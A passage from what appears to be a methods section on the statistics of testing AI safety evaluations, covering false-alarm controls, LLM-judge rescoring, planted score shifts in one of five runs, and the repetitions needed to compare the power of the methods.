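If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, 400 repetitions estimate it with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so between 12 and 28 alarms would be compatible with that rate. This many repetitions can reveal a serious fault but not a small one, since a test with a true rate of 7% would produce a count outside that range only about half of the time. With 2,000 repetitions, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

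The experiment would need 400,000 judged responses. Reusing the same runs in different groups of five would save money, but the repetitions would no longer be independent and the standard error would increase. Comparing two runs at a time instead of five would take 160,000 responses. Using a small open-weight model would cost even less, but it would not reveal problems with a commercial company's service.

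If there were too many alarms, the evaluator could have the judge rescore one stored set of responses several times, since any differences between these scores would come from the judge alone. The control cannot detect a judge's bias against one model's style, because all the responses come from the same model. It also covers only the case where all the models are equal.

The next stage would therefore plant a known difference in one of the five runs and leave the other four alone. Any difference reported among the six pairs of unaltered runs would be a false alarm. This would show how often pooled shuffling blames the wrong pair when one model is unusual. At least three kinds of change are worth planting:

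- **A heavier severe tail:** move 5% of the responses from low scores to 9. A single severe threshold should do best here.
- **A small general shift:** raise a fifth of the scores by one point. A test of means should do best.
- **A wider spread with the same mean:** move equal numbers of responses up and down. A test of means should fail, and an envelope has its best chance of winning.

Editing scores at random makes the change independent of the prompt, whereas real models tend to fail on particular prompts. A more realistic version would take a known share of the prompts and replace the model's responses with those from a copy that has lost its safety training.

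Comparing power would need more repetitions than the control. With 400 repetitions, the standard error of a power near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, and most of the methods in Arawjo's table differ by less than that. Several thousand repetitions would be feasible because planted changes can reuse stored responses. All the methods should analyse the same data sets, and higher power should not count in favour of a method whose false alarm rate exceeded 5% in the control.
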